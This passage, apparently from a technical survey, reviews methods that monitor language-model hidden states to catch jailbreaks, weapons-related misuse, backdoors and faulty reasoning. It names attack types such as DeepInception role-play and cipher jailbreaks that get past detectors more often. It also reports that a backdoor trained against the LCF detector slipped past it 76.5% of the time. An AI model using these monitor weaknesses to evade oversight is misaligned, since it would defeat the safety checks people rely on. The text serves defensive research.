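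At the start of a response, there are fewer tokens than the window length w. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) defines a window average that uses however many tokens exist so far. The paper's own detector replaces the fixed average with a small recurrent network, which learns what to carry forward from earlier tokens.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured the distance between two hidden-state trajectories that started close together. The distance fluctuated strongly from token to token, but grew more smoothly when measured over longer windows. The paper suggests that the model's effective state is spread across the whole context, so the latest token's state captures only part of it and a window captures more. If so, this is a reason to concatenate the states in a window rather than average them, because averaging discards their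 order.

### Running averages and the highest window

An exponentially weighted average does much the same job as score averaging but stores only one number:

m(t) = λ s(t) + (1 − λ) m(t−1)

Here s(t) is the score of token t, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older scores lose weight in the average. With λ = 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128.

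*LEAD-Drift* (2026), which is not about language models' hidden states, sets λ = 2/(W + 1) to match a running average to a window of W tokens. With independent noise, the running average then has the same variance as a flat W-token window and the same average lag of (W − 1)/2 tokens. Setting λ to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 therefore corresponds to a window of about 3, 6, 9 or 19 tokens. Unlike a flat window, a running average never drops old tokens completely.

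Windows can also taper towards the edges, which lets through less of the fast fluctuation than a flat window does. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tests tapered windows on a model's confidence in each token rather than on hidden states, but its example shows how much window length matters. In one maths solution, a flat window of 2,048 tokens kept only the slowest drift, while a tapered window of 256 tokens followed dips lasting a few hundred tokens.

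*AERIC* (2026) applies a running average with λ = 0.3 to hidden states to catch replies that are heading towards harm without being openly toxic. Each token's score is a prediction of whether harmful content is about to begin, minus evidence that the reply is supportive or cautious, plus a measure of how far the state has moved from the prompt's in an unsafe direction. On Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.714 for context-dependent dialogue and 0.858 for harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate safety model that reads the text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822. AERIC added 2.3% to response time, compared with 79.4% for the safety model.

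These AUROCs come from the running average at the end of the reply, where the last six tokens have about 88% of the weight. *AERIC* also reports that AUROC was stable across a range of λ. The result therefore doesn't depend on precisely tuned smoothing, but this stability doesn't show that smoothing produced the result.

To judge a whole response, a detector can take the highest window average, max A(t). The two earlier responses with token scores of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5 have the same mean and maximum, but with a window of three their highest averages are 5 and 3.67, so the windowed score depends on order. With a window of one token, it becomes the ordinary maximum, and with a window as long as the response, it becomes the ordinary mean, neither of which depends on order. Showing that a windowed score benefits from order therefore requires comparing it with both.

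### How much averaging helps

If an anomaly raises every token's score by one standard deviation, the shift is hard to distinguish from noise on a single token. If the noise is independent from token to token, the mean of eight scores has a standard deviation 1/√8, or about 0.35, times that of a single score, so the same shift is 2.83 standard deviations of the mean.

Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and a style, however, so their scores may rise and fall together. If the noise follows the first-order process described above, with correlation ρ between neighbours, the variance of the window mean is

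Var = (σ²/w) · [ 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/w) ρᵏ ], with k running from 1 to w − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For w = 8 and ρ = 0.8, the term in brackets is 4.84 and the standard deviation of the mean is 0.78. The shift is then only about 1.29 standard deviations. Eight such tokens are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and it would take a window of about 67 tokens to get back to 2.83.

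Correlation between tokens makes averaging much less effective at detecting shifts. With normally distributed noise and thresholds that 1% of normal windows exceed, a single shifted token crosses its threshold 9% of the time. The mean of eight shifted tokens crosses its threshold 69% of the time if the noise is independent, but only 15% if it is correlated. Assuming independence also makes the threshold too low, so one meant to flag 1% of normal windows would flag about 14% if the correlation were 0.8. Setting the threshold from the measured spread of window averages on normal responses avoids this error.

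Averaging also dilutes short anomalies. Two tokens that each score 4 standard deviations above normal raise the mean of an eight-token window by only 2 × 4/8 = 1. If the noise is independent between tokens, that is 2.83 standard deviations of the window's mean, less than the 4 for either token alone. A two-token window gives 5.66, and the mean of a 300-token response gives 0.46. A running average with λ = 0.2 gives 4.3, better than the eight-token window, because it gives recent tokens more weight. An average usually works best when it covers about as many tokens as the anomaly does, but a designer rarely knows that number in advance.

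### TrajGuard

TrajGuard, the jailbreak detector from Liu and colleagues, combines several kinds of averaging with a second model that reads the text. They fit its benign and malicious regions separately at each of the eight layers, with the states compressed to 64 dimensions. They set the alarm threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the running scores on benign validation data. As the model writes its reply, the detector goes through these steps at every token:

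1. At each of the eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and compresses the result.
2. It takes the distance from the benign region minus the distance from the malicious one.
3. It takes a truncated mean of the last eight of these differences, leaving out extreme values, and averages the result over the layers to get r̄(t).
4. It updates a running average, p(t) = 0.2 r̄(t) + 0.8 p(t−1), which starts at 0.
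5. If p(t) reaches the threshold at three tokens in a row, it pauses the reply and calls a language model as a judge. The judge reads the prompt and the partial reply and labels the reply safe or unsafe.
6. If the verdict is unsafe, it ends the reply. Otherwise it resets the running average to 0 and lets the model continue.

TrajGuard therefore averages states in step 1 and scores in step 3. Each stage adds delay. If they were all plain averages, the first would lag by 1 token, the second by 3.5 and the running average by 4. Waiting for three crossings adds another 2, for a total of about ten tokens. Liu and colleagues found that TrajGuard typically stopped attacks 18 to 33 tokens into the reply. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in elaborate role-play, took about 86 tokens to stop on average.

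The truncated mean makes the detector less sensitive to short anomalies. If the mean leaves out the two highest of the eight values, the two-token spike in the earlier example disappears. The published settings don't include the number of values left out.

The choice of layers is also open to question. Liu and colleagues take jailbreak states from a separate set of attacks and measure how far they must push each one in a random direction before it leaves the malicious region. They keep the eight layers with the smallest median distance, reasoning that these are the most sensitive. But a state that is already outside the region has a distance of zero, so the measure as defined can favour layers where jailbreaks don't resemble malicious instructions.

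They tested TrajGuard on 12 types of jailbreak, applied to 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. These are the average success rates:

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

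TrajGuard had the lowest rate on three of the four models. It was weakest against DeepInception and against attacks written in cipher, which still succeeded 6% to 19% and 10% to 19% of the time. On the larger Qwen3-32B, its average was about 5%. (The paper's text says 0.05%, apparently reading a fraction as a percentage.)

The comparison favours TrajGuard, though, because the separate safety models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were given only the prompts in these tests. TrajGuard's judge is also given part of the reply, where an encrypted request may have turned into readable instructions. Some of TrajGuard's advantage could come from access to the reply rather than from following hidden states.

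The judge also prevents most of the hidden-state detector's false alarms. On harmless requests to Vicuna-7B, including many that merely sound dangerous, the detector alone raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points over the undefended model. With the judge, the increase was 1.0 point. It was also 1.0 point when Liu and colleagues removed the detector and called the judge every 40 tokens. That version added 750 milliseconds per response, compared with 190 for the full system and 0.8 for the detector alone.

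In this test, the hidden states mainly saved time by selecting which replies the judge should read. TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per request on ordinary instructions and 0.47 times on harmless but sensitive ones. The results don't include attack success rates for the hidden-state detector or the judge alone, so it is unclear how many of the blocked attacks the judge would have caught without the detector.

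An appendix varies the smoothing on Vicuna-7B, with the judge always in place:

| Setting | Attack success | Rise in false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 4 tokens | 7% | 2.4 |
| Window of 8 (default) | 5% | 1.5 |
| Window of 12 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 1 crossing needed | 2% | 8.9 |
| 3 crossings (default) | 5% | 1.5 |
| 5 crossings | 10% | 0.8 |

Longer windows improved both measures over this range, while requiring more crossings reduced false positives but let more attacks through. The main paper and its appendices don't compare TrajGuard with unsmoothed scores. The shortest window tested is four tokens, and every test uses the running average. They also don't compare it with a mean or maximum of the same token scores, which would ignore their order, so the results don't show that order contributed anything.

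The results also don't show how well a detector would do with only benign examples. Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard training-free because they don't train a network, but it still needs malicious reference data, and it needs known jailbreaks for choosing layers. They acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and the model might be able to evade detection.

### Smoothing in production probes

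*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides better evidence that smoothing helps. The team trained a linear probe on the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They average the probe's logits (raw outputs) over 16 tokens during training, but switch to an exponentially weighted average in use because it needs only one stored number. Since the probe is linear, averaging its outputs is the same as scoring the average state.

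The training labels apply to whole conversations, even if the harm begins only halfway through. Ordinary training would therefore penalise the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless. To reduce this penalty, the loss weights each token by exp(z̄(t)), where z̄(t) is the smoothed output, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Three positions with smoothed outputs of −3, −3 and 2 get weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so the harmless opening contributes little to the loss.

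Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor weighting. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The TrajGuard paper lacks this comparison with unsmoothed scores. However, Cunningham and colleagues varied how they trained the probe, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing the scores when the probe is used.

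In the full system, the probe plays a similar role to TrajGuard's hidden-state detector. It monitors every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads the text. The final score combines both outputs. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system's decisions did not affect users during the trial.

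At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into dilution on a large scale. Their probes look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these results concern the reading of prompts and not generation. They trained the probes on short prompts and then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens:

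| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest exponentially weighted average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average in a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, after training with windows | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The plain mean missed nearly every attack because a short request has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the highest exponentially weighted average found the attacks but produced many false alarms. With λ = 0.5, this average is equivalent to a window of only three tokens, so it has many chances to reach a high value by accident in a very long prompt. This method also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The 10-token window, which uses learned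 weights for its tokens, kept both misses and false alarms low on long prompts.

The probe in the last row of the table was trained on windows, but when scoring it adds up the highest single-token values from ten separate readings, so its score ignores token order. Its overall error was 2.50%, against 2.64% for the version that also used windows when scoring, and Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. A probe that used the highest single-token values in training as well flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts and had an overall error of 5.35%. Windows may therefore have helped the probe learn without adding much when scoring. The evidence is limited, because results for the single-token versions varied a lot with the random starting point of training.

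### Requiring several suspicious windows

A windowed probe can still react to vocabulary. A toxicologist's harmless question may contain the same words as a request for a weapon, and a few of them close together can produce a high average. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make the probe depend on more than one such passage. They keep the 16-token averages of Cunningham and colleagues but train on the mean of the eight highest windows. They also add a penalty, for harmless conversations only, when the suspicious windows have very different scores:

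Penalty = Σₜ pₜ (z̄(t) − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ

The weight pₜ is larger for windows with higher scores, and μ is the average window score under these weights. In use, the method smooths the result again with λ = 0.1.

The formulas enforce coherence less than the paper's description suggests. Successive windows overlap by 15 tokens, so one extreme token raises the average of 16 windows. The eight highest windows can all contain that token, and if the other tokens all score the same, the mean of those eight windows equals the highest window's average. The penalty also ignores the windows' positions, so equally suspicious windows scattered throughout a conversation count as perfectly consistent.

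The method nevertheless improved results. He and colleagues measured a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones. On conversations about chemical weapons, training on the top eight windows raised this score from 78.9% to 81.0% on Llama 3.1, from 73.5% to 75.5% on Qwen3 and from 76.4% to 77.6% on Gemma 2. The penalty added another 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gain on Llama is no larger than the reported standard deviation of 2.8 points. Because the windows overlap, some of the improvement may come from spreading the training signal over more tokens.

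The windowed method had mixed results against order-blind probes. One of these, the softmax probe, averages all the token scores but gives higher ones more weight. On a difficult set of biology conversations, it scored 53.5% on Llama 3.1, against 68.3% for the windowed method, but on Gemma 2 it scored 73.1% against 74.0%. Order-blind probes did better on several general sets of high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues suggest that this is because those conversations had vaguer labels and were shorter, averaging about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related ones. They also report that long expert discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms. Averaging can't prevent these because the scores stay high over many tokens.

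## Measures of movement between successive states

Movement scores measure how far the states travel within a run by taking differences between successive states. A window average measures only how unusual the states in the run are. In principle, movement scores can detect a response whose states all stay in the normal region but move through it abnormally, for instance because the response jumps back and forth between two ordinary topics.

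### Steps, paths and turns

Let d(t) = h(l,t) − h(l,t−1) be the step into token t at layer l, and let h̄ be the mean of the response's T states at that layer. The usual measures are:

- Step size: ‖d(t)‖
- Path length: Σₜ ‖d(t)‖
- Net change: ‖h(l,T) − h(l,1)‖
- Turning angle: arccos( d(t)·d(t+1) / (‖d(t)‖ ‖d(t+1)‖) )
- Spread: (1/T) Σₜ ‖h(l,t) − h̄‖

The turning angle is a simple measure of curvature. It is 0° if the path goes straight on and 180° if it doubles back.

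Take a path in two dimensions through (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4), which are the corners of a rectangle. A second path visits the same four points but swaps the middle two:

| | Original order | Middle points swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | 3, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 5 |
| Path length | 10 | 14 |
| Turning angles | 90°, 90° | 143°, 143° |
| Net change | 4 | 4 |
| Spread | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Spread is a static score, so it doesn't depend on the order of the states. Every corner of the rectangle is 2.5 from the centre, whatever order the path visits them in. Path length and turning angle do depend on order, but both stay the same if the whole path is reversed, so neither distinguishes drift towards harm from drift away from it. Order affects net change only through which states come first and last.

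Step size also depends partly on spread. If the states vary around a steady mean with variance σ² and the correlation between neighbours is ρ, then

mean squared step = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between successive states, the mean squared step is 0.4. It rises to 1.6 if the variance increases to 4 or if the correlation drops to 0.2. Only the change in correlation is related to the order of the states, and dividing the mean squared step by the variance isolates it.

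Turning angles also need a baseline. If successive states were independent draws from one distribution, each step would tend to undo part of the previous one, because the state they share enters the two steps with opposite signs. In thousands of dimensions with similar variances, the angle between consecutive steps would be close to 120°. Noise alone would therefore produce a sharp turn at nearly every token, and smaller angles indicate sustained direction.

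### Movement in correct and incorrect reasoning

Furuya and Tanimura combine movement across tokens and movement across layers in one score, which they call StALT. Let u(l,t) be the size of the step from the previous token at layer l, and v(l,t) the size of the step from the previous layer at token t. Then

w(l,t) = exp( v(l,t)/τ ) / Σₖ exp( v(k,t)/τ )

StALT = 1/(T−1) · Σₜ Σₗ w(l,t) u(l,t)

The weights add up to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers where that token's vector changes most. The setting τ controls how concentrated they are on those layers. At the default τ of 1, if a token had layer steps of 10, 12 and 20, the third layer would get over 99.9% of the weight. The weights seem to be similarly concentrated in practice. On eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset for which the paper varies τ, the AUROC stays within 0.0001 as τ goes from almost zero, where the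 score uses only the layer with the largest change, up to 10. StALT is therefore usually close to an average of token steps, each taken at a single layer chosen for that token.

The idea came from comparing correct and incorrect solutions by Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. Token steps were larger in correct solutions, mostly towards the end and across many of the upper layers. Layer steps differed at only a few depths. Llama-3.1-8B, which does not have this training, showed little difference in either token steps or layer steps.

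Furuya and Tanimura then tested the score on seven models and five sets of questions. AUROC here is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with shortness of response as a baseline:

| Model | StALT | Mean token step, all layers | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
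| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Across all five datasets, StALT matched or beat the length baseline in 13 of 15 comparisons on the three Qwen3 reasoning models, but it lost all ten on the other two reasoning models, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss. The pattern StALT relies on first appeared in a Qwen3 model, so it may be partly a property of that family. In a separate check, limited to Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it isn't just a proxy for length there.

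Most of the signal remains when only the states' change of direction is measured, so the paper's figures don't give good support to its other conclusion, that the signal lies mainly in how far the states move. The test replaced step size with the cosine similarity of neighbouring states, and the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 on the three Qwen3 models. Cosine similarity falls as direction changes more, so a low AUROC is what to expect if correct solutions change direction more. Reversing the sign of the similarity gives 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for mean step size. On MATH-500 the reversed figures are 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 for mean step size.

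Other experiments tested how early the signal appears. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the first quarter of the tokens gave an AUROC of 0.69 and the first half gave 0.73, close to the 0.74 for the whole response. This is encouraging for live monitoring, although the end of the first quarter can't be located until the response is complete. The reasoning alone gave 0.75 and the final answer alone gave 0.57.

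StALT scores also depend on the model's training and the task. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on worked solutions lowered StALT steadily while accuracy on the same problems rose slightly. Switching on the model's extended reasoning raised both StALT and accuracy on maths problems. But on graduate-level science questions, the highest StALT came from the version with extended reasoning switched off, which was much less accurate. A threshold set for one version or subject could therefore fail on another.

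This evidence does not isolate the effect of token order. StALT takes order into account by design, but under the formula above, greater spread alone would also raise the score, and the paper's baselines do not include spread at a single layer.

### Totals, averages and longer units

*Tracing the Traces* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Cumulative change was often larger for incorrect solutions, which the paper interprets as a sign of less stable reasoning, while net change was generally larger for correct ones. The two papers can both be right, because a longer solution can have a smaller average step but a larger total. For example, a correct solution with 1,000 steps of average size 11 has a total of 11,000, while an incorrect one with 3,000 steps of average size 10 has a total of 30,000. Comparing totals therefore requires some adjustment for length, and "more movement" is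 ambiguous unless a paper states whether it adds or averages the steps.

Movement can also be measured between reasoning steps instead of tokens. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) averages the states of all the tokens in one reasoning step, such as a sentence, and follows the path from one step to the next. The method assumes that correct reasoning can move through many topics as long as each transition resembles those of coherent reasoning, and that the first error appears as a brief departure from this pattern, which need not be a large movement. The component that learns the normal transitions uses step-by-step correctness labels, so it can't score new text itself. The evaluation also counts every step after the first error as incorrect, which could reward a score that simply rises towards the end.

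A plain average within a step has the drawback of giving later tokens no extra weight. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that these tokens carry a fuller summary of the step, including any mistake in it, because attention lets them draw on the earlier ones.

### Two trajectories that start together

A different kind of measure compares two responses. *Chaos in reason* adds a tiny random change to the embeddings of a prompt, runs the original and altered versions, and follows the distance between their hidden states:

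d(t) = 1 − x(t)·y(t) / (‖x(t)‖ ‖y(t)‖)

Here x(t) and y(t) are the two runs' states at token t. In a classic chaotic system, such as a weather model, a small initial difference d₀ grows roughly as d₀ exp(λt), with λ above zero. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B always choose the most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness.

Smooth exponential growth fitted the results poorly. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text and differed only in their hidden states, where the difference sometimes shrank. When the runs later produced different tokens, the distance jumped. The researchers therefore also measured sensitivity by the number of tokens before the first differing token.

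Distances between single states were noisy and corresponded poorly to differences in meaning. Comparing windows of tokens gave a clearer signal. The main analysis used windows of 16 tokens, and windows of 8 or 32 gave similar results. Embeddings of whole sentences also gave smoother curves. The windowed cosine distance averages the states in each window before comparing them, so the improvement doesn't require the order of tokens within the window.

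The paper also uses distances that compare whole stretches of the two paths. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point on either path and the nearest point on the other. It ignores order even when its inputs are sequences, so it is 0 for the two paths around the rectangle, which visit the same points. The discrete Fréchet distance accounts for order by requiring forward movement along both paths. It is the smallest possible value of the largest gap between them, which is 4 for the same two paths.

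Restricting attention to recent tokens showed how the small difference passes from token to token. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short attention spans, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate spans, they did not diverge, because the altered prompt fell outside the attention span before it could change a token. With longer spans, they diverged after a delay. This supports the idea that the model's effective state extends over many tokens.

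These results don't establish a working detector, because the experiments included no jailbreaks or wrong answers to detect, and the trajectory results come from one small model. A monitor would also need a second run for comparison, and once the two runs produce different words, the distance between them mostly reflects the difference in text.

### Movement through the layers

Three better-known methods measure how hidden states move from layer to layer. Their results don't show that token order matters, because each method first averages over tokens or uses only a single token. Shuffling the stored states of a response doesn't change their average at any layer, so the path between the averages also stays the same.

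Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced an early version called TV-Score. It averages the states of all output tokens at each layer to get y(l), then computes f(l), the squared Mahalanobis distance of y(l) from the reference set at that layer:

TV-Score = (1/L) Σₗ | f(l) − f(l−1) |

The TV-Score measures change in distance from the reference, which can differ from the distance travelled. If the averages at four successive layers were the corners of the rectangle, with the reference mean at the centre and equal variances, the TV-Score would be 0 even though the path length would be 10.

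Wang and colleagues tested whether TV-Score could recognise unfamiliar kinds of maths problem. They trained Llama2-7B on simple arithmetic word problems and used these as the reference set. TV-Score had an average AUROC of 0.988 for distinguishing them from problems in areas such as geometry and number theory, and 0.926 for distinguishing them from other sets of arithmetic problems. Mahalanobis distance on the output states, which doesn't use the path through the layers, had AUROCs of 0.749 and 0.445. Using the layer path clearly helped to recognise new types of problem, but TV-Score was only weakly related to whether an answer was correct, with a rank correlation of about 0.15.

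*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects false answers with a score that combines dispersion and drift. Dispersion is the spread defined above, averaged over all layers. To calculate drift, the method selects the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token, averages their states at each layer, and then takes the mean distance between the averages of successive layers. The score rescales dispersion and drift and weights them equally. The theory is that false answers have lower values of both.

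Drift does not measure quite what its name implies. The method selects tokens again at every layer, so the average can shift because it covers different tokens, even if no token's own state has moved much. Ding and colleagues report these AUROCs for the parts and the whole on a set of reading-comprehension questions:

| Model | Dispersion | Drift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.643 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
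| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.985 |

Dispersion alone came within five points of the full score on three of the four models, and the full score is no more sensitive to token order than dispersion is. The very high figures in the last row are due more to an easy test than to the method, since the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simple measure of its uncertainty, already reached 0.933 there. An adapted D²HScore also performs much worse after length matching, which further weakens the evidence.

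The third method, LCF, averages no tokens at all. As *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* describes it, the detector reads the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything:

1. At each layer, it computes the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of the step to the next layer from the average step for normal prompts.
2. It puts these distances on a common scale across layers.
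3. It combines them using Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, so that moderate deviations at several layers can add up to an alarm.

The method needs only 200 normal examples. Across seven kinds of backdoor and two kinds of planted behaviour, it missed an average of 0.7% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. The paper's headline figures for the last two are 1.3% and 4.2%, because each excludes one backdoored model that also misbehaved on clean prompts. The method flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, and 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks that use an optimised string of characters.

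The false-positive rate in the backdoor tests was about 12% to 16%, above the 10% target and high for everyday use. When an attacker trained the backdoor to evade the detector, one of three backdoor types got past it 76.5% of the time under the strongest evasion pressure tested. Still, these are good results for a method that sees no attacks in advance. The method uses only how one token's state changes across layers, so a method that tracks states from token to token would have to improve on these results to show that following the response is worthwhile. The paper also notes that LCF detects a shift in the state but not a change in its spread, and suggests that detecting hallucinations may require measuring spread.

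### Ordinary causes of large movement

Much of the movement between successive states comes from the change of token itself. At layer 0 this is the only source, and part of it persists because later layers add to the embedding without erasing it. *Chaos in reason* found that states after the first layer behaved much like random vectors, with different tokens nearly at right angles and repeated tokens coinciding. If those vectors had length 1, nearly every step would be about 1.41, whether the next token was a comma or part of a dangerous instruction.

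Leaving out the embedding layer (layer 0), as StALT does, therefore removes only the most obvious part of the problem. In Furuya and Tanimura's own tests with all layers weighted equally, leaving it out didn't change the AUROC to two decimal places for any of the ten combinations of model and dataset they report.

Deeper layers respond more to content, so a change of topic can produce a large step there. In *Chaos in reason*, the last-layer states stayed in one region and then moved abruptly to another, often when the text changed subject. Numbered lists and repeated recommendation templates kept bringing the states back to similar regions. The path through such a list could be long and have many sharp turns even when nothing was wrong.

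Some large changes may be good signs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* cites research in which words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" coincided with sharp rises in the information that hidden states carry about the correct answer. A detector that flags every large change as a fault could therefore flag a model correcting its own mistake.

Normalising each state to length 1 removes steps that only lengthen or shorten the vector, such as the one from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The squared step size then equals 2(1 − cosine similarity), so step size and cosine distance rank steps identically. Scaling each coordinate by its normal variation, as LCF does for layer steps, stops coordinates that always move a lot from dominating the score.

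Neither kind of normalisation removes the effect of a change of topic, because the state's direction does change. The reference set therefore has to contain such changes, and it has to match the setting. In tests with malicious code hidden in material the model was asked to process, LCF flagged all of the code among ordinary emails. Among programming questions, where code is normal, it flagged 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. General instructions didn't work as a reference set for either setting, so the researchers had to calibrate the detector separately on emails and on programming questions.

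## Sequence autoencoders and next-state predictors

Path length, turning angle and the other movement scores have fixed formulas, so someone has to decide in advance which kind of movement is suspicious. A sequence model learns this from normal examples instead. A sequence autoencoder compresses a run of hidden states and then reconstructs it, while a next-state predictor predicts each hidden state from the earlier ones. For both, a large error is treated as a sign of an anomaly. Both models can use token order, but they can also detect anomalies without it.

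### Training on normal responses

An early version of the autoencoder came from Malhotra and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection*. They trained a recurrent network to rebuild normal sensor recordings and scored each time point by the rebuilding error. The same recipe works for any sequence of vectors. For one layer's hidden states it looks like this:

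```
TRAIN on normal responses
  split the responses into training, validation and calibration sets
  compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation (training set)
  standardise the states and find their top 64 principal components
  cut each reduced sequence into windows of w tokens
  repeat until the error on validation windows stops falling:
      code    = encoder(window)
      rebuilt = decoder(code)
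      loss    = mean squared difference between window and rebuilt
      adjust encoder and decoder to lower the loss
  score the calibration windows and choose an alarm threshold

SCORE a new response
  apply the stored standardisation and components
  for each window: error = difference between window and decoder(encoder(window))
  return the errors in order
```

The data has to be split into training and validation sets by response. Overlapping windows from one response share most of their tokens, so if some went into training and others into validation, the validation error would be misleadingly low.

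Standardising stops coordinates with a wide normal range from dominating. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) also corrects for operating conditions, which heavily affect the sensor readings of the simulated jet engines it studies. A small network predicts each reading from three operating settings, and the autoencoder receives only the difference between the actual and predicted readings. A comparable step for hidden states would subtract the average state for the current token, which should remove some of the movement caused merely by a change of word.

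A response of 300 tokens contains 285 windows of 16 tokens if the window moves one token at a time. If it moves eight at a time, there are only 36, and the last four tokens get no score. The alternative is to feed in whole responses, padded with empty positions to a common length. The loss must then skip the padding. With k numbers per reduced state, and b(t) equal to 1 for a real token and 0 for padding, the loss for one sequence is

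Loss = Σₜ b(t) ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² / ( k Σₜ b(t) )

where x(t) is the standardised and reduced hidden state and x̂(t) is the rebuilt one. Training minimises the average of this over all sequences. Afifi, Elhendawi and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder*, used the absolute difference instead of the squared one because occasional large spikes affect it less.

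### LSTM and GRU encoders

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the states one at a time and carries two vectors forward, a cell c(t) that stores information and an output y(t). Gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much it forgets, stores and outputs:

forget gate: f = σ( W x(t) + U y(t−1) + b )

input gate i and output gate o: the same form, each with its own W, U and b

new content: g = tanh( W x(t) + U y(t−1) + b ), again with its own weights

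c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

y(t) = o · tanh( c(t) )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the dots denote coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of vectors. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so reordering the tokens generally changes the final output.

With d inputs and n units, each of the four sets of weights has dn numbers in W, n² in U and n in b, so one layer has 4(dn + n² + n) parameters. A layer with 256 units that takes the full 4,096-dimensional hidden states has 4,457,472 parameters, 94% of which are in the W matrices that multiply the input. Reducing the hidden states to 64 dimensions lowers the total to 328,704. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the cell and the output and has only three sets of weights, so with 64-dimensional inputs it would have 246,528 parameters.

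The decoder is usually a second LSTM that starts from the encoder's final vector. In Malhotra and colleagues' design, it reconstructs the sequence in reverse order, using each value it produces to help produce the next. If the hidden states are first reduced to 64 dimensions, an encoder and decoder with 256 units each, plus a final layer that maps 256 numbers back to 64, have 673,856 parameters in total. Without the reduction, the total is about 10 million, which is a lot to fit on a few hundred normal responses.

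### Transformer encoders and three kinds of mask

A transformer encoder reads the whole window at once and uses attention to combine positions. It needs an explicit signal for each token's position, because otherwise attention treats its input as an unordered set and the detector ignores token order. A causal mask, described below, also gives some information about position.

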